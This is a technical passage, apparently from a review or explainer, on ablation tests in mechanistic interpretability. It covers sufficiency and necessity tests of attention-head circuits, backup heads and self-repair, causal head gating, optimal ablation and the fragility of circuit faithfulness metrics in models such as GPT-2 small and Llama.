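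The parts of these circuits are much smaller than whole heads. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as a key to find the mark and the second's as a value to copy the mark's type to the last position.

When Gao and colleagues kept only the circuit and replaced the rest of the model with averages, the model still reached the target loss. Removing the circuit and keeping everything else severely impaired performance. In these models, then, the parts whose removal stops the behaviour are also enough to produce it, to the extent that averages are a fair replacement for the other parts. They acknowledge that this kind of ablation is an imperfect test, and they also had to delete by hand some unnecessary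 nodes that the automatic pruning left in.

They found further evidence in mistakes that could be predicted from the circuits. In one task, the model has to close a nested list with two brackets. Its circuit estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model failed on long nested lists, and so did similarly capable ordinary models. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of check. Their circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. The share of prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, but it was only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the name that already occurred twice. These checks test the intact model, so the pruning can't have created the result.

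Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so the method is unlikely to work directly on the largest models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), points out that a circuit describes what its weights do on only one task. It tries instead to explain single weights across many kinds of text. It scores each explanation by removing the weight and measuring how much of the effect the explanation accounts for.

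### What "perfect after pruning" means

A perfect score after pruning three of a model's 576 heads supports opposite conclusions depending on the test. In a disabling test, the score means that the behaviour never occurred without those heads, so the model needed at least one of them on every prompt. If the test is keep-only, the behaviour always occurred without them, so the model could do without all three.

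Pruning fewer heads makes a perfect disabling score more informative but a perfect keep-only score less informative.

Most keep-only results are also only loosely "perfect". Gao and colleagues stop at a target loss, and Haider and colleagues define their goal to allow some extra error. Chowdhary and colleagues count a set as sufficient if it recovers at least a quarter of the lost score. A circuit can meet any of these standards and still give wrong answers, so a claim that it is sufficient has to include the standard used.

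### What the tests leave running

The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are sufficient only together with the MLPs, which stayed on during the test. Turning off every MLP after the first lowered the full model's logit difference to −1.1, so the repeated name had a higher logit than the other name. Removing only the first MLP had a similar effect.

*A Implies B* also lets the MLPs' outputs change during the intervention, because MLPs can't move information between positions. That is a good reason when asking which heads carry the information, but a weaker one when asking how the model solves the puzzle, because an MLP can transform what a head delivers. The study found that most MLPs had little effect when patched individually, but the same was true of most of the later MLPs in GPT-2 small, which had a large effect together.

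Methods that also prune MLPs can support a stronger claim, but that claim covers both heads and MLPs. The circuit Haider and colleagues found for the name task consists of 34 heads and parts of six MLPs. In Gao and colleagues' work, the string-closing head depends on two MLP neurons for its key and value.

A circuit may also be sufficient on one type of prompt but not another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits for the name task on sentence variants that the search didn't use, such as ones with the names in a different order or with three people. The circuits' faithfulness scores differ across variants.

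A keep-only test of Lee and colleagues' three heads should, like their disabling test, switch the other heads off only when the model is about to write its verdict, so that the arithmetic still works. It should also leave the MLPs on. The test would have to include wrong attempts, because a damaged model that wrote "this works" after every attempt would get a perfect score on correct solutions without checking anything. Correct solutions are enough in a disabling test because the prediction there is that the model will reject them.

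## Why can a behaviour survive the removal of heads that carry it?

A low success rate in a disabling test shows that the model can usually do without the removed heads, but it doesn't rule out that the intact model uses them. For example, switching off one selection of heads in Lee and colleagues' 14B model almost never stopped verification completely, but those heads may have influenced the verdict when they were on.

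Suppose head H adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer. The answer could survive H's removal in three ways:

- Another head was already supplying the same information (a duplicate).
- A later head contributes little while H is on, but takes over when H is off (a backup).
- A later component works against the answer in response to H, and stops when H is off (an opposing component).

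The table gives invented numbers for each case.

| Other component | Its contribution, before → after removing H | Everything else | Logit difference, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | +3 → +3 | −2 | 4 → 1 |
| Backup | 0 → +2 | −1 | 2 → 1 |
| Opposing component | −2 → 0 | +1 | 2 → 1 |

The model still gives the right answer in every row, so a test that counts changed answers would give 0%, just as it would for a head that does nothing. The logit difference is more informative. It falls by the full 3 in the duplicate case but only by 1 in the other two, where a later component makes up for most of the loss. But even the logit difference can miss a duplicate if both heads feed a later component that needs the signal from only one of them.

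### Early head-pruning studies

Researchers first noticed how many heads a model can lose when they studied translation models, which use an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads in a trained English–French model without retraining it. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Removing each of the encoder's 96 heads individually changed the score significantly in only eight cases, and in four of those the score went up.

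We can't conclude that the other 88 heads did nothing, because the heads' effects clearly overlapped. The published changes from removing each of the 96 heads alone add up to a gain of about 2.6 points, so if the effects were independent, removing most of the encoder's heads should have done no harm. But when Michel and colleagues removed 80% of them together, the score fell to around 30. A loss this large may also include general damage.

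They also removed heads from the whole model, starting with those its error was least sensitive to. They could remove about 20% of the heads before quality dropped sharply, and about 40% in BERT, an early language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Ordering the heads by their individual removal effects gave worse results, which also suggests that the effect of removing one head poorly predicts the effect of removing many.

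In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave each of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model a learned gate and added a training penalty for every gate that stayed open. Removing 38 of the heads this way lowered the model's BLEU score by only 0.15. The heads removed last tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject.

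But Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned it, so the remaining heads could take on new functions. Some heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The result therefore shows that ten heads can be enough after the model adapts, not that the original model made no use of the other 38. Retraining probably explains much of the gap between the loss of 0.15 points here and the loss of about six in Michel and colleagues' encoder, although the models and languages also differed.

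Later theoretical work suggests why a model might have spare heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified attention layer in which H heads must pick up F hidden features. About H − F heads could be removed without much loss, so a layer with eight heads and five features would have about three to spare. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that spreading a layer's capacity over several heads reduces interference between the relations it stores, and that this predicts both specialised heads and some that a researcher can safely prune. Neither paper identifies which heads in a real language model are spare.

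### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

To find out whether later components compensate for a missing head, researchers compare what the head itself adds to the answer with what the model loses without it. Rushing and Nanda (2024) make this comparison in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

1. Calculate the head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through any later component. This is the dot product of the head's output with the vector that the model uses to compute that logit, with the final normalisation held fixed.
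2. Replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and calculate how much the direct effect changes. The replacement usually has a direct effect near zero, so the change is roughly minus the original direct effect.
3. Let all the later components react to the replacement, and record how much the right token's logit changes. This is the total effect of the removal.
4. Subtract the change in direct effect from the total effect:

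self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model made up for 60% of the head's direct effect.

Repeating the calculation for each later component shows where the 0.3 came from. Suppose a later head's direct effect rises from 0.05 to 0.17, and an MLP's rises from −0.20 to −0.10. The head has acted as a backup and contributed 0.12, while the MLP has contributed 0.10 because its negative effect has shrunk. The remaining 0.08 comes from the final normalisation.

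Self-repair is a net figure, so it can understate compensation. If removing the head also deprived a later head of information it needed, the logit might lose another 0.3 and regain 0.6 through backups, and the measured self-repair would still be 0.3. It is also a poor guide to how much a head matters when that head works mainly through other components. Lee and colleagues' three heads seem to act partly by activating "solved" neurons, so their direct effect on the verdict could be small even if the model depends heavily on them.

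### Backups and opposing components in practice

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both kinds of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They expected each replacement to weaken the model's answer by at least as much as the layer's direct effect, because later layers might also depend on its output. For most prompts and layers, it weakened the answer by less.

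In one example from McGrath and colleagues, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Several late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less after the removal. When McGrath and colleagues removed middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later attention layers accounted for more of the response when an early layer was removed, while almost all of the response to removing layer 23 of 32 came from the MLPs.

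Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model also has backups but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components, which would favour models with backups. They also warn that the more important a component is, the more robust the model may be to losing it. Ranking components by the effect of removing them could then miss some of the most important ones.

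Removing a whole layer is drastic, so it was unclear whether a model would also compensate for the loss of a single head. Rushing and Nanda tested this on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B, a small open model. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In several model families, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete.

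The amount of repair also varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model repaired almost nothing, and sometimes it overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit. A researcher therefore can't correct a success rate by assuming that, say, 70% of every head's effect is repaired.

Rushing and Nanda think a backup may often be an ordinary head that performs a task when an earlier head hasn't. On this view, the earlier head normally performs the task and removes the signal that the task needs doing. If that head is missing, the signal stays and a later head responds to it. Some of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, where the heads that Wang and colleagues classed as backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text. But heads that perform very basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, didn't seem to have replacements.

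Opposing components can also be quite specific. When the three main name movers are removed from GPT-2 small, the two negative name movers have less to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair according to *Copy Suppression* (2023). The backup heads worked by a different mechanism. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation in MLPs. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. However, different neurons helped on different prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

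### Repair by normalisation

Some self-repair involves no backup or opposing component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running state by a number S that grows with the state's length. Removing a head often shortens the state, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything else in the state counts for slightly more. If no other component reacts, the logit changes by:

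(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that normalisation compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, S fell on about 91% of the tokens examined when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

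Repair by the final normalisation affects logits more than success rates. The normalisation multiplies every token's score by the same factor, which can make a head look less important on a continuous measure. Apart from the effect of a constant term in some models, it can't change which token scores highest, so it can't restore an answer that removing the head would have changed.

### Layers that correct each other

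A newer study, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), suggests that components routinely oppose each other in many models. It compared what neighbouring layers add to the running state, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added, mostly through its MLP. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions.

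Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the earlier layer's contribution to test whether the next layer was responding to it. Doubling the contribution strengthened the next layer's opposition, and shrinking it weakened the opposition almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer could switch to adding some of the missing content, especially early in the model. They caution that this effect may be a separate form of self-repair, because a model never loses a layer's output in normal use.

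In some of the directions where the earlier layer's output was strongest, the next layer subtracted about one unit for every unit the earlier layer added, while in others it added about half a unit more. If a head wrote mainly in directions where the next layer subtracts, removing the head would also remove the subtraction, and the final answer might hardly change. Patrawala and colleagues studied whole layers, so they didn't test this for single heads. They also found no such pattern in GPT-2, which does show self-repair, so layer-by-layer correction can't be the full explanation.

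### Causal head gating

If heads can replace one another, researchers need to test them in combination, but there are too many combinations to try them all. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead adjust all the heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), leave the model's weights unchanged, and fit the gates so that the model predicts the right answers as well as possible.

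Prediction alone can't determine the gate value for a head that makes no difference, because any value works equally well. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates in three stages.

1. They first fit the gates with no pressure either way.
2. Starting from those values, they fit them again with a small reward for open gates. Call the result G⁺.
3. Starting from the same values, they fit them with a small reward for closed gates. Call the result G⁻.

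A head that the task depends on should stay on even when the fit rewards turning it off, and a harmful head should stay off even when the fit rewards turning it on. An irrelevant head ends up on or off depending on which the fit rewards.

| Label | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

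(The main text of the paper swaps the two gates in the last formula. That would give a perfectly irrelevant head a score of 0, so it must be a mistake.)

Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on grammar, common sense and mathematics. They checked the heads' labels by switching heads on and off in order of their scores. Removing heads labelled facilitating made the right answer less probable, removing those labelled interfering made it more probable, and removing those labelled irrelevant changed little.

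However, Nam and colleagues ran the fit ten times for each model and task with different random seeds, and the labels often changed between runs. The table shows the share of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5, as a range across the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
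| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

Redundancy would produce this pattern. In the earlier example, where a behaviour needs head h1 and at least one of h2 and h3, a fit that favours closed gates has to keep h1 but can drop either h2 or h3. Over ten fits, h1 would always be facilitating, while h2 and h3 would each be facilitating in some fits and irrelevant in the rest. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient sets of heads with little overlap. Heads seem to be less interchangeable in mathematics, since many more of them are facilitating in every fit.

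Besides one helpful head replacing another, the same head can be facilitating in one fit and interfering in another. In the 8B model, 68.5% of heads were facilitating for grammar in at least one fit and 59.2% were interfering in at least one. These add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of heads had both labels across the fits. A head's effect may depend on which others are on, as Nam and colleagues argue. Some of the variation could also be noise, because the gate value of a head with little influence barely affects how good the fit is.

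Whether a behaviour survives can also depend on how the prompt presents the task. In another experiment, Nam and colleagues fitted gates to make a model fail word tasks when the prompt gave an instruction, but still succeed when it gave examples. They then tested the model on a task left out of the fitting, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with an instruction, but only to 92% with examples. Someone who tested only prompts with examples would have thought the closed heads barely mattered.

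### Telling a redundant head from an irrelevant one

The most direct test is to remove the suspected substitutes together, since removing only one of two redundant components has little effect, as Kadem and Zheng point out. Joint removal doesn't expose a component that opposes the answer, though, because removing that component only helps the answer. To test for an opposing component, the researcher can remove H and hold the other component at its original output, so that its output can't change in response.

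Applied to the invented example at the start of this section, the two tests give different results for each case:

| Other component | Logit difference with both removed | Logit difference with H removed and the other held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | −2 (answer changes) | +1 (answer survives) |
| Backup | −1 (answer changes) | −1 (answer changes) |
| Opposing component | +1 (answer survives) | −1 (answer changes) |

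If a head H were irrelevant, the answer would normally stay the same whether the researcher removed H alone or together with another component. The researcher should also remove the other component alone, because if that changes the answer, the joint removal provides no evidence about H.

A researcher can choose which components to test together with a head H by removing H and looking for later components whose direct effects change. This finds backups and opposing components but not duplicates, because a duplicate does the same thing whether H is on or off. Finding duplicates requires a search that removes many heads at once, as causal head gating does.

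Holding later components fixed is a form of path patching that tests only the direct route from H to the answer. Path patching can also test longer routes. For Lee and colleagues' three heads, one could change only what the "solved" neurons receive from them, hold the neurons' other inputs fixed, and see whether the verdict changes. If it did, the heads would have a causal role by that route, even if the model could produce the same verdict without them. Rushing and Nanda suggest path patching because it disturbs the model less than replacing a head's output everywhere. They also suggest freezing the normalisation factor, which rules out repair by rescaling.

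Repeated searches help when the researcher doesn't know which heads might be substitutes. A head that one search leaves out may belong to another sufficient set, so it is more likely to be irrelevant if ten searches with different seeds all leave it out. Nam and colleagues relied on this when they compared their labels with the results of activation patching. They gave each head its highest facilitation score from 10 or 20 fits, and the heads that patching had identified scored much higher than the rest. Taking the highest of many scores also favours heads that scored well once by chance, so a researcher should check such a head by switching it off within the set where it seemed to matter.

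## Does the rate show a lost mechanism or a damaged model?

A disabling test can produce a high success rate either because the removed heads carried information that the behaviour needs, or because removing them disturbed the model so badly that it failed for some other reason. The rate alone doesn't show which happened. To find out, researchers have to vary what they put in place of the heads' output, and check what happens when they remove other heads or give the model other tasks.

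### How a replacement value can do damage

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates the harm an ablation does into deletion, where later components lose information about the prompt, and spoofing, where the replacement value itself distorts what they compute. The replacement value might make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one. It might also conflict with the rest of the running state in a way that never happened in training, so that later components respond unpredictably. Only deletion is evidence that the head carried information the behaviour needs.

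Suppose a head writes the number 10 into the running state on every prompt. This output carries no information about the prompt, but the later components were trained with the 10 in place, so they may fail on every prompt if a researcher zeroes the head. The ablation would then have a 100% success rate without removing any information about the prompt. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason researchers regard zero ablation as aggressive. In its experiments, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when the rest were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages.

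Now suppose the head writes 9 if the repeated name came first in the sentence and 11 if it came second, that both cases are equally common, and that a later head uses this number to avoid the repeated name. On a prompt that calls for a 9, the choice of ablation matters a great deal:

| Ablation | Replacement | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The value is far outside the range seen in training, so the response is hard to predict |
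| Mean | 10 | The value favours neither name, although no single prompt produces it |
| Resample | 9 or 11 | The value is realistic, but half the time it points to the wrong name |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm, probably about 10 | The model loses the information with little other disturbance |

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that a variety of common interventions push a model's internal states outside their natural range. The change is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can trigger behaviour that normally stays dormant. The paper offers no general method for telling which has happened. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such a method is hard to develop because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known answers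 to check a method against.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. They replace a component's output with the constant a* that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) over prompts x

M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and L measures how much the two differ. Optimal ablation uses the constant a with the lowest average loss, and no replacement that ignores the prompt can do better. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so their average loss can't be lower. Resample ablation in effect draws a constant at random for each prompt, so its average loss is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the loss of the best one. Any loss beyond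 that of optimal ablation must therefore come from the replacement value, not from the missing information.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small's name task, ablating one head or MLP at a time. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. By this reasoning, nearly nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing. But a typical component has little to do with the name task, so these may be large shares of small effects, and they don't show that nine-tenths of an important head's effect is spurious.

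Zero ablation also ranked the components differently from counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson used as a reference. Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. A researcher who zeroes heads to find the important ones could therefore choose a rather different set.

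Optimal ablation suits disabling tests because if a behaviour stops even with the least harmful constant in place, damage is a less likely explanation. In keep-only tests, it is lenient. For circuits with 1,000 connections, Li and Janson report 62% less loss than with mean ablation and 88% less than with resample ablation. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than researchers had thought. That may be right, but the search also tuned the constants for everything outside the circuit, and some of those constants may have helped the circuit work.

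### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies that had reported high-scoring circuits and found that no two used the same test method. They then retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for the name task. Wang and colleagues had originally kept the circuit's heads at the specified token positions, replaced other heads' outputs with averages, and recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

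Three changes to that test affected the score:

- Replacing averages with outputs from single prompts lowered it. The difference was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues ablated whole heads, but not when they ablated connections.
- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads, which leaves extra connections between the remaining heads intact.
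- Keeping the circuit's heads on only at the specified positions gave higher scores than ignoring position in the ablation.

The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. The circuit therefore didn't match the full model well, and Miller and colleagues think such a score would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in it.

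Smaller details also affected the score. It rose as Miller and colleagues averaged over more reference sentences, and it was higher for one order of the names than for the other. It also depended on whether they averaged the logit differences before computing a percentage or computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so comparing the averages gives a score of 100%. But the circuit recovers 50% on one prompt and 300% on the other, and those percentages average 175%.

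The example also shows that an average near 100% can hide large errors on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread of scores for the name circuit, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Some of the most extreme scores may come from dividing by a logit difference close to zero, but this is less likely to explain the wide spread in the middle of the distribution. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A success rate might not reveal this mismatch, since the right name has the higher logit on both prompts in the example.

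Miller and colleagues saw similar changes in two other circuits. One came from a small attention-only model that fills in argument names in descriptions of Python functions. Its connection-level score was much higher with averages than with outputs from single prompts. The other came from Pythia-2.8B, on the task of classifying athletes as football, baseball or basketball players. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, it was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it was never right, because the replacement pointed to a wrong answer. A disabling test that counts wrong answers would therefore give about 67% with averages and 100% with the other athlete's activations, although the model had lost all information about the original athlete in both cases.

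### The ablation partly determines the task

Miller and colleagues argue that asking for the best circuit on a set of prompts makes no sense without specifying the ablation. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program instead of training. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection into its attention head matters only because it carries token positions, which are the same on every prompt. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact.

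Both results are correct, because whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. An earlier study had compared the output of three circuit-finding programs with the zero-ablation circuit, although the programs used resample ablation or an approximation of it. After Miller and colleagues adapted two of the programs to work on connections, all three found the resample-ablation circuit perfectly.

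Later work confirms that whether a circuit passes can depend on the ablation method. Senthil Kumar retested some of his circuits by replacing activations with averages instead of activations from a matched prompt. On the Python task, the circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while a circuit for Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that still passed when the ablation method changed usually kept most of the model, which suggests that the method matters more when a researcher removes more.

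*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that, in its models with at least 410 million parameters, circuits kept 35–90% accuracy under zero ablation if every component kept all its outgoing connections. If the components kept only their selected connections, accuracy was at most 0.5%. Miller and colleagues had seen the score go up when they ablated connections, so restricting a circuit to selected connections can raise or lower the score.

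Some results hold up under every ablation method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts containing sums whose answers are all one too high, a pattern that a model can learn to imitate. When the heads that seemed to add the extra one were ablated, the model always gave the ordinary sum, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, averages or values chosen separately for each prompt. This is good evidence of a lost mechanism, because a badly damaged model would be unlikely to do ordinary addition perfectly.

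Accounting for the loss of other heads can also make the choice of ablation less important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares methods for finding the backup heads in GPT-2 small's name task, scoring each by how reliably it ranks backups above other heads (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement value. A ranking that accounts for the loss of other heads scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across all four values tested.

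Researchers still disagree about which ablation to use by default. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the objection that averages can put a model in an unnatural state, but they found that mean ablation produced much more complete circuits than activation patching, which made good scores easier to get but produced unsatisfying circuits. The disagreement about zero ablation is mostly about whether to use it in the main test. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses it only as a robustness check, because it is harsher than mean ablation. With zero ablation, the heads chosen by one of the paper's methods did very well in the keep-only test on a Llama model, but removing them did much less harm than removing the heads in the proposed circuit. One explanation in the paper is that zero ablation had also removed heads that interfered with the task.

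### Huang's controls

Huang zeroed heads throughout, rather than varying the replacement value, and checked the results against controls. The faulty program that Huang had audited zeroed part of a layer's output after the projection. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 small, the correlation between the faulty and correct head effects was 0.001, compared with 0.057 in GPT-2 small. In both models, the two top-five lists had no heads in common. Properly removing a set of heads chosen by the faulty program could still damage the model, so a drop in performance wouldn't expose the mistake.

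Huang tested GPT-2 small on a copying task and an arithmetic task, with 200 prompts each. In the copying task, the model saw four unrelated words, then the first three again, and had to produce the fourth. It did so 99.5% of the time. In the arithmetic task, it had to add two numbers between 1 and 20, and it never gave the correct sum.

Accuracy was of little use to Huang on either task. On arithmetic, it couldn't fall any further, and an intervention success rate would have had no eligible cases. On copying, it could reflect a large loss but not a moderate drop in confidence. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. The average for copying was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. A loss of 0.41 nats would lower that to about 29%, and the right word could still be the model's first choice.

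Huang chose the heads by removing each of the 144 in turn and measuring the loss on half of the copying prompts. The five with the largest effects were L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. Huang then measured their effects on the other half, so that luck in the selection couldn't inflate the result. Huang compared these five with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with another 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen five but contained none of them.

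| Heads removed | Average loss on held-out copying prompts |
|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 nats |
| Random heads | 0.029 nats |
| Other heads in the same layers | 0.051 nats |

None of the 2,000 control sets matched the chosen heads. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in both halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974. So the five heads matter more for copying than most others, and their layers don't explain why. But Huang compared the sets by averaging the 144 single-head results and didn't remove five heads at once, so the study doesn't show how much damage removing all five together would do.

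Huang then tested whether the effect was specific to copying. Removing one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability on arithmetic by about 0.273 nats, two-thirds as much as on copying, a difference of 0.139 nats. About 77 of 1,000 random sets showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In one larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed in advance to reporting, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). Some of the damage may therefore be general. Three of the five heads are in the first layer, whose output is available to every later layer, so removing them could easily affect many tasks.

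In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads did pass the specificity test, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). But arithmetic is a poor comparison for both models because neither can do it, so the test measures changes in the probability of answers they wouldn't have given anyway. A task the models perform well would show more clearly whether removing the heads leaves their other abilities intact. Huang also didn't repeat the experiment with averages in place of zeros.

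### Damage to other tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a much larger test of specificity, with five models and six tasks that included addition, logic, the name task and science questions. For each task, they found the heads and MLPs that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They zeroed this set and compared the result with a random set that had the same number of heads and MLPs:

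necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

If removing the random set lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 80%, and removing the circuit lowers it from 90% to 35%, necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 50%. Removing most circuits did clearly more harm than removing their random controls. However, removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another. Li and Subramani report that their conclusions also hold under mean ablation.

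A set of components can beat a matched random control because the model needs it for every task. This is a serious problem for claims about circuits, but much of the problem seems to come from MLPs, which attention-head circuits exclude. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks; 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One of those heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token.

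Components can also be fairly specific to one task, as in the case of addition. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the circuit paired with it, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing the components that distinguished one circuit from another hurt other tasks at least as much as the target task.

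### The three verification heads

Lee and colleagues compared their three heads with five random sets of three, but they drew those sets from all 36 layers, while L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14 are all in layer 17. There is about a 65% chance that none of the random sets contained a head from that layer. The comparison makes it unlikely that removing any three heads would stop verification, but it provides very little evidence about whether removing any three heads from layer 17 would.

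That possibility matters because layer 17 comes directly before layers 18 to 36, where Lee and colleagues looked for the effects of the "solved" neurons. Damage to layer 17 might disrupt those effects even if the removed heads had nothing to do with the target number. The same amount of damage near the end of the model would reach fewer of them.

A layer-matched control would be easy to run. The layer has 16 heads, so there are only 559 other sets of three, and testing them all on 300 puzzles would take about 17 million tokens. The best controls are the 286 sets that contain none of the original three heads. If few or none of these stopped verification when zeroed, the layer alone couldn't explain the result. A stricter control would also match the size of the heads' outputs, because zeroing a head with large outputs changes the running state more.

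The timing of the intervention is good evidence against some kinds of damage. The heads were off only at the verdicts, so the ablation couldn't have directly disrupted the arithmetic. The model also kept writing sensible text, with false verdicts such as "(not 62)" in the right format.

This coherence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the heads were back on for most of the text. The ablation mainly affected the choice between "this" and "not", and "not" is usually the more common verdict, since the model often makes several wrong attempts before a right one. A model that couldn't judge the attempt, whatever the reason, might default to "not" and produce output that looks just as coherent. In the 14B model, by contrast, malformed outputs became much more common when Lee and colleagues removed the largest set of heads, which is a clearer sign of general damage.

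Replacing the zeros with averages would help, but the choice of reference prompts matters. An average over correct solutions would preserve the signal the heads send when an attempt matches the target, so the model might keep accepting its solutions. An average over wrong attempts would supply a signal that the attempt failed. Optimal ablation has the same problem if the researcher fits the constant only to correct solutions, because the best constant could then make the model accept. Both methods need a mixture of correct and wrong attempts.

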